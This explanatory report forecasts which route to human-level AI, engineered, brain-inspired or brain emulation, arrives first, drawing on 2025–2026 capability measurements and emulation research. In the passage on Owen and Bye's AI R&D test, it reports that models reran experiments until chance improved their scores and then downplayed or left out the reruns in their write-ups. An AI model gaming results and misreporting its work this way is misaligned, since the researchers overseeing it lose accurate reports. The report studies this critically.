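# Which route to human-level AI arrives first, and what progress on one route says about the others

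## What are the routes to human-level AI, and what does it mean for one to arrive first?

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is software that can do virtually all the cognitive work a person can do. To try to build it, engineers can design and train a program without copying the brain in any detail, as the large AI companies do today. They can also study how the brain produces intelligence and build a machine on the same principles, or scan one person's brain finely enough to run a working copy of it on a computer. Each of these is a route, meaning a research programme that could produce human-level AI by itself.

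In late 2026, the engineered route is far ahead of the others. Forecasters have to decide what that lead, or a sudden end to it, implies for the other routes. Fast progress in machine learning might mean that a copied brain will also come sooner, or only that it is less likely to come first.

### Three routes and what each one needs

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, set out this three-way division and mapped the technologies behind each route.

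Engineered AI, which Eth called "de novo" AGI, starts from algorithms that programmers devise. Today that means machine learning, in which a training procedure repeatedly adjusts a very large number of values in a program to improve its guesses about examples, until the program can do the task. Eth listed two direct requirements, AI research and computing hardware, and thought that the two would suffice if advanced enough. Faster chips also let researchers test more algorithms, and better algorithms help to design chips.

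Brain-inspired AI, called "neuromorphic" in older texts, takes principles from the brain without copying any one brain. In a 2014 essay for The Conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that we already know some of these principles: the brain is a neural network, it learns from reward, and it handles perception in layers. Perhaps only a few more remain to be found, and programmers could then build a working system without getting the biology right. This route needs neuroscience and hardware, but it can tolerate gaps in the neuroscience because, as Eth noted, designers can fill them with other algorithms that do the same job.

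Whole brain emulation allows much less improvisation. In Bostrom's outline, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them through microscopes. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice to recover the connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers add a mathematical description of how each type of neuron behaves, and a large computer runs the result as an emulation, or "em".

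A wiring diagram does not show how strongly or how often neurons fire. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists recording activity in living brains as a capability that emulation needs, alongside mapping the brain's structure and running the model in a real or simulated body. Researchers disagree about how much recording is enough. Eth argued that much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells and synapses, so emulation would probably require nanoscale probes, not yet built, that could observe synapses at work in a living brain on a large scale. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, in their 2008 roadmap, had proposed doing without such probes by scanning dead tissue on many machines at once and refining the neuron models through laboratory experiments. If Eth is right, emulation depends on an invention that the other routes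 can probably do without, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom's approach mostly requires far more equipment of existing kinds. The 2025 report treats the level of detail that a faithful emulation requires as an open empirical question.

The same paper distinguishes emulating a mind from imitating its output. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the brain behind it. An emulation has to produce its behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. The diary model therefore counts as engineered AI, even if it sounds human.

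Other boundaries between routes are less clear. Eth placed a simulation of a generic human brain, one that matches no particular person, somewhere between brain-inspired AI and emulation. *Four Paths to AI* (Connell and Livingston, 2007) classed neural networks as "emulation" because their appeal at the time was their resemblance to the brain. Almost everyone now counts them as ordinary engineering. A dispute over which route came first could therefore become a dispute over labels, particularly if the winning system borrows one or two ideas from neuroscience. A workable test is to call the system brain-inspired if its builders needed a discovery about the brain to succeed, and engineered if they could have reached the same design by trial and error on a benchmark.

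### Rival programmes inside engineered AI

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) divides engineered AI into two paths. On the "manual" path, researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, such as attention mechanisms or external memory, and then combine dozens or hundreds of them into one machine. On the other path, researchers write an AI-generating algorithm (the "AI-GA" of the title) that searches for the design automatically. The algorithm would have to discover network architectures and learning rules, and generate a steady supply of training environments at the right level of difficulty. Clune considered generating environments the hardest and least studied of these tasks.

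Clune thought the automated path was somewhat more likely to come first, but said he was highly uncertain. His main evidence was the history of computer vision. Programmers first wrote vision systems by hand, and later designed visual features by hand and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they let the system learn everything, and it did better. He added that evolution had already produced human minds by a simple automatic process, so the approach can work in principle. The objection is that it may need too much computing power. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study group's summary of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a quick calculation suggested that rerunning evolution on computers would be out of reach for a century unless someone finds a more efficient version. Clune conceded that the manual path makes better use of limited computing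 power.

Scaling language models, the best-known programme of recent years, has features of both the manual and automated paths. People choose the architecture and the training rule, as on the manual path. But the parts are few, and the system learns nearly everything it knows from data as its makers add more text and computing power. Clune wrote that if a few simple building blocks proved to be enough, the result would look more like his automated path than the manual one. The idea behind scaling is older than language models. Connell and Livingston called it "emergence", the view that researchers already have the essentials and need only supply more knowledge, speed or experience.

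A news report that language models have stopped improving does not show that engineered AI has stopped improving, because a rival programme on the same route may still be making progress.

Clune also described a "mimic path", the faithful reconstruction of animal brains, and doubted that it would be fastest. If a small artificial network could do everything that a column of cortex does, an engineer would use the network, while a strict mimic would keep simulating the column in full detail, which takes more computation. The tools for observing a working brain are also hard to build, and the people who pursue this path are not aiming solely at general AI. Clune's manual path includes AI that takes principles from neuroscience and rebuilds them in any form that works. His mimic path is thus close to emulation, and he had no separate category for brain-inspired AI.

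### Better researchers as an indirect path

Bostrom's 2014 book has a longer list because it covers any intelligence far beyond the human level. Its five paths are artificial intelligence (including brain-inspired AI), whole brain emulation, biological enhancement of human brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations.

The last three routes do not yield human-level software. *SRG 4*, the same study group's summary of that part of the book, describes each of them. Genetic selection might eventually produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has yet lived. Organisations become more capable when people communicate better, have well-aligned incentives and pool what they know. Bostrom expected little from brain-computer interfaces because implants carry serious health risks, eyes and ears already bring in information efficiently, and the brain's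 own processing is probably the tighter limit.

These paths mainly produce better researchers. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams of the book's argument, has arrows from enhanced brains and better organisations back to work on AI and emulation. In his essay, Bostrom expected enhancement to make the machines arrive sooner, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. Enhancement therefore changes how fast the three routes progress and does not need its own place in the order. Bostrom also took the number of paths as a reason to expect that one of them will succeed, but the strength of that reason depends on how many obstacles the paths share.

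### Four questions that are easy to run together

People who ask which route will win may want to know whether a route can ever work, when it will arrive, whether it will arrive before the others, or how news about it should change their beliefs about the others.

The route most certain to work eventually may not be the most likely to arrive first. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) judged biology-inspired approaches more certain to succeed in the end, because researchers can take apart, piece by piece, the one physical system already known to be intelligent. But he added that an unnatural or hybrid approach might well succeed sooner.

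A route's arrival time is the date at which it first produces human-level AI. Nobody knows that date, so a forecaster spreads probability over many years and may assign some to "never". The hazard rate is the chance that a route arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. Davidson's forecasting model in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* uses the same idea. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* describes the model as treating each calendar year as another trial at building AGI, with the same unknown probability of success each time. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the chance of arrival within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

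In an invented example, engineered AI has a hazard rate of 10% a year, emulation has 2%, and neither affects the other. Engineered AI then has a 65% chance of arriving within ten years, and emulation has an 18% chance. In any year that begins with neither in existence, engineered AI arrives alone with probability 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098, emulation arrives alone with probability 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018, and both arrive with probability 0.002. Dividing each probability by their total, 0.118, gives engineered AI an 83% chance of arriving first, emulation a 15% chance, and a tie about a 2% chance.

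Now suppose that engineered AI stalls, meaning that its measured progress slows or stops, and forecasters therefore cut its hazard rate to 2%. Emulation's chance of coming first rises from 15% to almost 50%, although nothing has happened in emulation research and emulation's chance of arriving within ten years is still 18%.

The forecasters might also read the stall as a sign that intelligence is harder to reproduce by any method than they had thought. If they therefore halve emulation's hazard rate to 1%, its chance of arriving within ten years falls to about 10%, but its chance of arriving first is 33%, more than twice what it was before the stall.

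The possibility that a route cannot work at all needs separate treatment, because any fixed hazard rate above zero implies eventual success. Suppose there is a 40% chance that emulation is impossible, and the original 2% annual rate applies only if it is possible. The chance of success within ten years then drops from 18% to 11%, and the chance that emulation ever succeeds cannot exceed 60%. Each year without an emulation is also slight evidence that it is impossible.

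Nobody can observe a hazard rate directly, and a stall is weak evidence about it. Connell and Livingston wrote in 2007 that AI seemed to have stalled about halfway to human level. The shift to fully learned vision systems that Clune describes came within roughly five years. Someone who had cut their estimate of the hazard rate for engineered AI to almost zero in 2007 would have had to raise it soon afterwards.

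The first arrival would also change when every other route arrives. Clune observed that general AI from one path could speed up the science on the others. A forecast that puts engineered AI in 2030 and emulation in 2070 is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies whether human-level AI systems work on emulation during those forty years.

### Why the order matters

Most people who study which route will arrive first do so because they think some routes are safer than others. Eth wanted emulation first because a copied person would bring along human values such as compassion, would probably improve itself more slowly than an engineered system, and could then help design engineered AI more carefully. Bostrom worried about brain-inspired AI, which people could build without fully understanding it, and which would not inherit a person's values as an emulation might. He also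 expected emulation research to advance brain-inspired AI before anyone had a working emulation, so pursuing emulation as the safest route could lead to brain-inspired AI, the most dangerous route, arriving first.

Eth accepted that risk and supported emulation only if it gained ground against brain-inspired AI. To address the spillover problem, he favoured nanoscale probes over neuroscience in general, because emulation probably needs them and brain-inspired AI probably doesn't. *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the study group's notes, records another of Bostrom's doubts, which is that even if emulations come first, the world may still face a second transition when engineered AI follows.

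## How far has each route come by the end of 2026?

In late 2026, the best engineered systems can complete some software projects that would take a skilled person a week. The fruit fly is the most complex animal whose whole brain anyone has modeled, even at a basic level. It has about 140,000 neurons, compared with a human's 86 billion. Progress in brain-inspired AI is harder to judge because its researchers share no measure of it.

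### Engineered AI

The strongest systems are large language models that work as agents, which plan a task, write and run code, look at the results and try again. A widely quoted measure of their progress is the "time horizon" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR hires experienced professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes the professionals. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%.

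The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

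The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). In January 2026 the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. Faisal (2026), drawing on coverage in The Information, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier rate.

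The longest horizons are rough estimates. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. For the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new suite with much longer tasks, but most of the suite's human times are also estimates.

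The growth rate seems to be more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the earlier analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic timing error as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

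Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth in time horizons less impressive than it looked and the recent growth more impressive, since models have kept up the pace where each doubling is harder.

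*Humanity's Last Exam* tests knowledge and reasoning with very hard questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 could use tools, which may account for part of the rise.

### Where engineered AI is still weak

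People can mark exams with an answer key, and a program can check most of the tasks behind the time horizon. Models do worse when someone has to judge the quality of the work. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers could use, and the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, where a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". But the suite has few such tasks, so nobody can yet estimate how fast models' judgment is improving.

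The results are similar for ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two of the six lead its index of AI capabilities.

In OpenAI's own research, agents can evidently do some tasks that take days but still fail at many that take hours. In September the company announced an automated "research intern", which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Two months later, company figures reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) showed agents completing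 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failing 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's time horizon badly overstates what AI can do at work. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Naam calculated that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. He also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the chart.

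The size of Naam's gap is open to dispute. He had no METR measurements for these models, so he inferred their horizons from the Epoch AI index, and he acknowledges the criticism that this may be the wrong tool. Employees may also give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, which would lower the internal figure. But only a very large error would close a gap of more than thirtyfold, and Hong's results support the same conclusion. The long horizons are real, but they apply to self-contained tasks with clear instructions. METR compares the test conditions to those of a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project.

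Epoch AI has also tested whether models can invent new methods, which matters a great deal for this route because AI that could do so might speed up its own development. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) took a training technique from a recent paper that two leading models had never seen. They gave each model 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, no internet access, and the task of finding a new technique that beat a strong existing baseline. They then compared any improvement with what the human researchers had achieved.

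GPT-5.6 Sol did best. On a generous reading, its method delivered 35% of the human technique's gain, but it also made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains from lucky reruns, the figure fell to 15%. Most of the method also seemed to come from earlier work. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly, and Sol's left them out.

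Newer models had probably seen the paper during training, so for them the test was closer to carrying out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique, but its version still performed worse than the original. Fable 5.1 tried the technique and dropped it after several bad results. So these models have trouble with execution as well as with ideas.

This test is demanding but small, covering a single discovery that had worked well enough to publish. Most research ideas fail, so a human team starting from nothing with the same budget might have failed too. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models do far better than those of a year ago would have. The result is therefore good evidence that AI could not run this kind of research alone in autumn 2026, but weak evidence about how long that will last.

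### Whole brain emulation, animal by animal

Emulation is a tiny field by comparison. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and probably no more than 5,000 even if you count people in the neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software.

They also propose a minimum standard for an emulation. The model must include at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, follow an accurate map of the connections, and represent different cell types. It must also run at the timescale on which neurons fire. It can treat each neuron as a simple unit without any shape. A model can meet this standard and still be inaccurate.

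The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers first mapped its wiring in 1986. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) count about ten such datasets on *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report. Yet the best recordings of neural activity cover only about half of the worm's neurons. Simulations that link models of the nervous system and the body can reproduce some basic behaviours.

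Researchers have complete, checked wiring diagrams of an adult female fruit fly's brain and an adult male's whole central nervous system. The female's brain contains about 50 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. Models of the entire brain have correctly predicted how particular neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming.

The larval zebrafish has a brain of similar size, about 100,000 neurons, and is transparent enough for researchers to record activity in about 80% of the brain with microscopes, the most for any animal. By September 2025, several teams had imaged whole zebrafish brains finely enough to see synapses, and software had traced the neurons, but people were still correcting its errors. An emulation needs both a wiring map and recordings, ideally from the same individual, but the fly has the better map and the fish has the better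 recordings.

A mouse has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece of its brain mapped in full is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or about 0.2% of the brain. Microscopes can record about a million neurons in the mouse's cortex at once, but too slowly to catch each time a neuron fires. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a nonprofit in Seattle, described a model of 230,000 neurons from one column of the mouse's visual cortex, about 0.3% of the animal's neurons.

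The largest comparable map of human brain tissue also covers about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Scanning methods such as fMRI cover the whole brain but cannot pick out single neurons. Some teams have simulated nearly as many simplified neurons as a human brain contains, but only to test whether computers could handle the load. These networks do not reproduce any person's brain, because there is no complete human wiring diagram to copy.

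The field's biggest shortage is of experimental data, according to the short summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' project, also titled *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025). Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ calculations per second and one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Memory and the speed at which data moves between chips are tighter limits than calculation speed.

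The supply of data is growing at a moderate pace. According to the summary, data acquisition has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. The full report gives a hundredfold increase in the data rate of brain recordings since 2008, or about fifteenfold per decade. The two figures cover different periods and probably count different things. The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish, halving roughly every five years. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled, and correcting the software's mistakes in them takes more human labour.

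Some of the people behind these assessments have a stake in the field. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the report, owns shares in the brain emulation company Eon Systems, which the project discloses. The figures for wiring and recording are easy to check against published datasets. Claims that a model behaves like a real fly deserve more caution, because the field has no standard test for that. A simulated insect can walk convincingly because someone programmed its legs well, regardless of how its brain model works. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that also compare the model's neural activity with the animal's and check whether both react similarly when an experimenter switches particular neurons on or off.

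### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

The clearest example of the problem is the worm C. elegans, which nobody has faithfully emulated forty years after the first map of its 300 neurons. This is probably both because the wiring leaves out most of what an emulation needs and because very few people have tried, none with a large budget. It is hard to say how much of the delay each reason explains.

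The electron microscopes used to trace the wiring capture little of the chemistry. They do not show which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels a neuron has, and these determine how strong a connection is and how easily the cell fires. Most maps also include little information about neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave, for instance when an animal is hungry or afraid. A modeller has to fill in these values by other means.

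Recordings of a living brain help, but many different settings can produce the same recording. For example, a neuron that stays silent throughout an experiment may have weak inputs, or another neuron may be suppressing it. To tell which, researchers need to switch off the other neuron rather than just watch. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want more experiments with optogenetics, a technique that uses light to turn chosen neurons on and off.

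Mapping a brain's wiring destroys it, so researchers must record all the neural activity they need from an animal first, and datasets that combine the two are very rare. For a long time, wiring maps of large brains are likely to cover more neurons than activity recordings do. Emulating a mammal will then depend on working out what a neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

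A wiring diagram also records the brain at only one moment. Real synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and this is a large part of how animals learn. In the simplest models the connection strengths never change, so the model can react to the world but cannot learn from it. Modellers can add rules for how synapses change, but they have little data on which rules are right. A copy of a human brain with fixed connection strengths might answer questions about its past, but it could not form lasting memories or learn a new job, so it would fall well short of both human-level AI and the original person.

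### Brain-inspired AI

Serious work on this route takes several forms. Chip-makers build "neuromorphic" hardware, mainly to save energy. Its circuits send brief pulses, as neurons do. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, is building a learning system based on a theory of how columns of cortex model objects. The brain maps described above could supply more ideas. The Allen Institute hopes that emulation research will lead to AI that learns more efficiently and uses less power.

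Progress here is hard to measure because neuron counts and energy use, which are easy to measure, don't show how intelligent a system is. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, about sixteen times as many as a mouse has. It has nothing like a mouse's abilities, and Intel did not build it to have them. Similarly, a very energy-efficient chip may run a program that is not intelligent at all.

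Counting discoveries about the brain would not help much either, because nobody knows how many more a builder needs. A brain-inspired system could at least be compared with a language model by giving both the same tests. But people tend to stop crediting this route with its successes, as they did with neural networks once they counted them as engineering. Direct comparisons between AI and brains are also scarce. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists studies comparing AI with insect brains among projects that funders could still start for about a million dollars.

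### Comparing the measures

Measured progress is fastest in engineered AI, but nobody knows what measurement would show that it had reached human level. The goal for emulation is partly clear, since a complete map of a human brain would cover about 86 billion neurons, but it is not known how much detail about each neuron a working copy needs.

| Route | What researchers measure | Latest value | How fast it moves | Is the human-level value known? |
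|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered AI | Length of software task, in human time, that a model completes half the time | About a working week | Doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2025; now about every 3.6 months | No. People carry out projects that last years, and the tasks are mostly software |
| Engineered AI | Score on *Humanity's Last Exam* | 74.2% | Up from 8% in 22 months | No. Even a perfect score would not show that a system can do most jobs |
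| Engineered AI | Quality of work that needs judgment | Below human standard on the few existing tests | Improving, but with too few tests to give a rate | Roughly: the standard of a competent employee |
| Whole brain emulation | Largest complete wiring diagram | Fruit fly, about 140,000 neurons | Up from about 300 neurons in 1986 | Yes for the number of neurons, about 86 billion; no for the detail |
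| Whole brain emulation | Cost of mapping one neuron | About $100 in zebrafish | Halves about every five years | No. A low price makes a map affordable but does not make the model work |
| Whole brain emulation | Data from recordings of living brains | About a million mouse neurons at once, without each firing | Fivefold to fifteenfold per decade | No. Nobody knows how much recording is enough |
| Brain-inspired AI | No agreed measure | None | Unknown | No. Nobody knows how many principles are missing |

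## How is a progress rate turned into an arrival date?

A forecaster needs a measure, a trend and an endpoint to turn a rate of progress into a date. The endpoint is the value the measure will have reached when human-level AI exists. If the measure grows exponentially, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings remaining, which is log₂(endpoint ÷ current value).

The longest time horizon, for example, is now about a working week, or 40 hours. If human-level AI arrives when the horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow fiftyfold, which is 5.6 doublings. That would take until mid-2028 at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or until early 2030 at the older pace of seven months.

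An error in the current value shifts the arrival date by a limited amount. Naam calculated that METR's chart overstates what AI can do inside OpenAI by a factor of 33. Correcting for that would add five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. An error in the doubling time matters more because it changes the length of every remaining doubling, and estimates of it depend on which years the forecaster uses. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

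The endpoint is usually the weakest part of the calculation. Nothing in METR's data singles out a working year as the right task length. If the right length is ten years, the arrival date is one year later at the fast pace and two years later at the slow one, which a forecaster could tolerate. But perhaps no task length is enough, because a model could finish any self-contained software task and still be bad at other work. The formula would then accurately predict when models reach the endpoint, but not when they reach human-level AI. The measure can also become unusable before models reach the endpoint, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that AI capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

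Emulation needs several technologies at once, so one trend line is not enough.

### Sandberg's model of emulation

The most explicit attempt to date emulation is by Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model draws each unknown quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results spread. Sandberg's model does the following in each run:

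1. It draws the level of detail that an emulation needs. The average is a model of the electrical behaviour within each neuron, which experts at an earlier workshop had favoured, and the draw typically lands within about one level of that. The level determines how much computing power a human brain requires.
2. It draws a budget for computing, between $1 million and $1 billion. Every tenfold range is equally likely, so a budget of $1–10 million comes up as often as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
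3. It draws a future for computing prices. The model takes a random sample of historical data and fits an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially and then flattens. Hardware is ready in the year when the budget first buys enough computing power.
4. It draws a year within the next three decades when serious work on scanning begins, and then the time that scanning takes, which averages about ten years.
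5. It draws the time that neuroscientists need, from the same starting year, to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This spread is much wider, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

An emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready, so its date is the latest of the three.

Emulation needs all three requirements, so it can be much less likely by a given year than any one of them. If each requirement independently has a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three are ready is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. For an even chance of emulation by 2050, each requirement would need a 79% chance. The effect is somewhat weaker in Sandberg's model because scanning and neuroscience start in the same year and so tend to be early or late together.

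Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. In version 1.2 of the paper, the median arrival date is 2064. A quarter of the dates fall before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and 2.4% fall before 2040. Hardware is the last requirement to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

These dates cover only the runs in which emulation arrives. In the other 20%, computing power levels off before it is sufficient, so the overall chance of an emulation by 2064 is about 40%, not 50%. Even that is generous, because the model assumes that brains are computable and that a scan can capture what matters. Sandberg did not estimate a probability for either assumption.

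The results also depend on which historical computing data the model uses. Earlier versions of the paper used data that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001, and version 1.2 uses a dataset from 2006. An appendix gives the results for an exponential curve that never flattens.

| Assumption about computing | Median date, if emulation ever arrives | Middle half of dates | Runs in which hardware is never sufficient |
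|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, 2006 data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Exponential curve | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

With Nordhaus's data the median arrival date is five years earlier, but more than half of all runs fail. If computing power levels off at a low value, only the runs that drew a modest requirement can succeed, and those tend to succeed early. The runs with higher requirements fail and so don't count toward the median, which they would have made later. The overall chance of an emulation by 2059 on these data is only about 25%, so the median alone makes them look too favorable to emulation.

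### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson praised the model on his blog, Overcoming Bias, but objected to the flattening curve, which implies that the cost of computing will soon reach a permanent floor. In many runs the floor is so high that growing a human brain will always be cheaper than running one on a machine. Hanson called this "crazy implausible". He could accept that progress in computing will slow, but saw no reason for it to stop while artificial hardware was still far more expensive than biology, which is itself poorly optimised. He also pointed out that a fixed range of budgets leaves out economic growth, since a richer world could spend more on the same project.

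Hanson is probably right about the chance that emulation ever arrives. The 20% and 51% failure rates come almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, and Sandberg himself says nobody should treat the 20% as a serious bound. Switching to an exponential curve, which eventually reaches any requirement, removes the floor but makes the median arrival date 51 years later, because a single exponential fitted to the whole history of computing misses the faster growth after 2000. Sandberg notes that a forecaster could fit a steeper curve to recent years, and get almost any growth rate by choosing the starting year.

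The data are consistent with many such choices. In version 1.2, the 90% range for how much computing power a dollar will buy in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude.

Developments since 2014 have made the argument about hardware less important. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest kind of neuron would need about 20,000 GPUs, roughly the number in a large data centre. If neurons that simple are enough for an emulation, the hardware is nearly ready, and the arrival date depends on scanning and neuroscience. If an emulation has to represent individual proteins, Sandberg's model predicts that hardware will probably never be powerful enough.

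### Success after a long period without visible progress

The last requirement to be met also affects how much warning people get. If it is hardware, researchers will already have emulated small animals and will be waiting for computers big enough to run a human brain, so everyone will be able to see human emulation coming. If it is neuroscience, Sandberg thinks a breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after society has decided that the field is failing and stopped watching it.

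This is because emulation arrives only when the last of its three requirements is met. While the neuroscience is missing, better scanners and cheaper computers don't produce better emulations, so a chart of working emulations stays flat even though the other two requirements are improving or complete. When the neuroscience arrives, the scanners and computers are ready, and there may be enough spare computing power to run many copies immediately or a few very fast.

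The flat chart is therefore poor evidence about how much longer we will wait. Sandberg also doubts that anyone can estimate the neuroscience date from comparable projects. Turning a scan into a working model might resemble a large engineering project or an unsolved problem in basic science, and researchers probably won't know which until they have done most of the work.

### Schons's dates for the mouse and the human

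Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, thinks an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years with about $100 million of investment. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

Schons calls these numbers optimistic and attaches large error bars. The costs could easily be ten times as high. A mouse emulation could take ten years longer and a human emulation 20 to 50 years longer, which would move the human emulation from the late 2040s to somewhere between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Because all the error bars extend towards later dates, the late 2040s are near the early end of what Schons expects. Sandberg's 2064 is a median, so the two dates are not directly comparable.

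Schons used to find the idea absurd. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a wiring diagram of the mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and correcting the software's tracing errors by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks the job could take five years and $100 million. One reason is PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research that cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. Another is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses. The nonprofit E11 Bio is also developing protein labels that give each neuron its own colour code.

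A rough calculation shows how much the date depends on such tools. Proofreading a rodent neuron costs about $1,000. If costs keep halving every five years, as they have historically, the price will fall to 50 cents in about 55 years, around 2080. At that price, proofreading a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $43 billion. If PATHFINDER achieves its eightyfold saving on mammalian brains, the price would drop by the equivalent of more than six halvings at once, and the date would move to about 2050. Schons does not derive his date this way, and the calculation may count some progress twice, because similar improvements produced the historical trend. But it shows that a date in the 2040s requires costs to fall faster than they have so far.

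Even then, the money would pay only for a map of the brain's wiring. Schons expects that recording the activity of every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain impossible in the near term. He considers the alternative, inferring that activity from the brain's structure and chemistry, promising but speculative.

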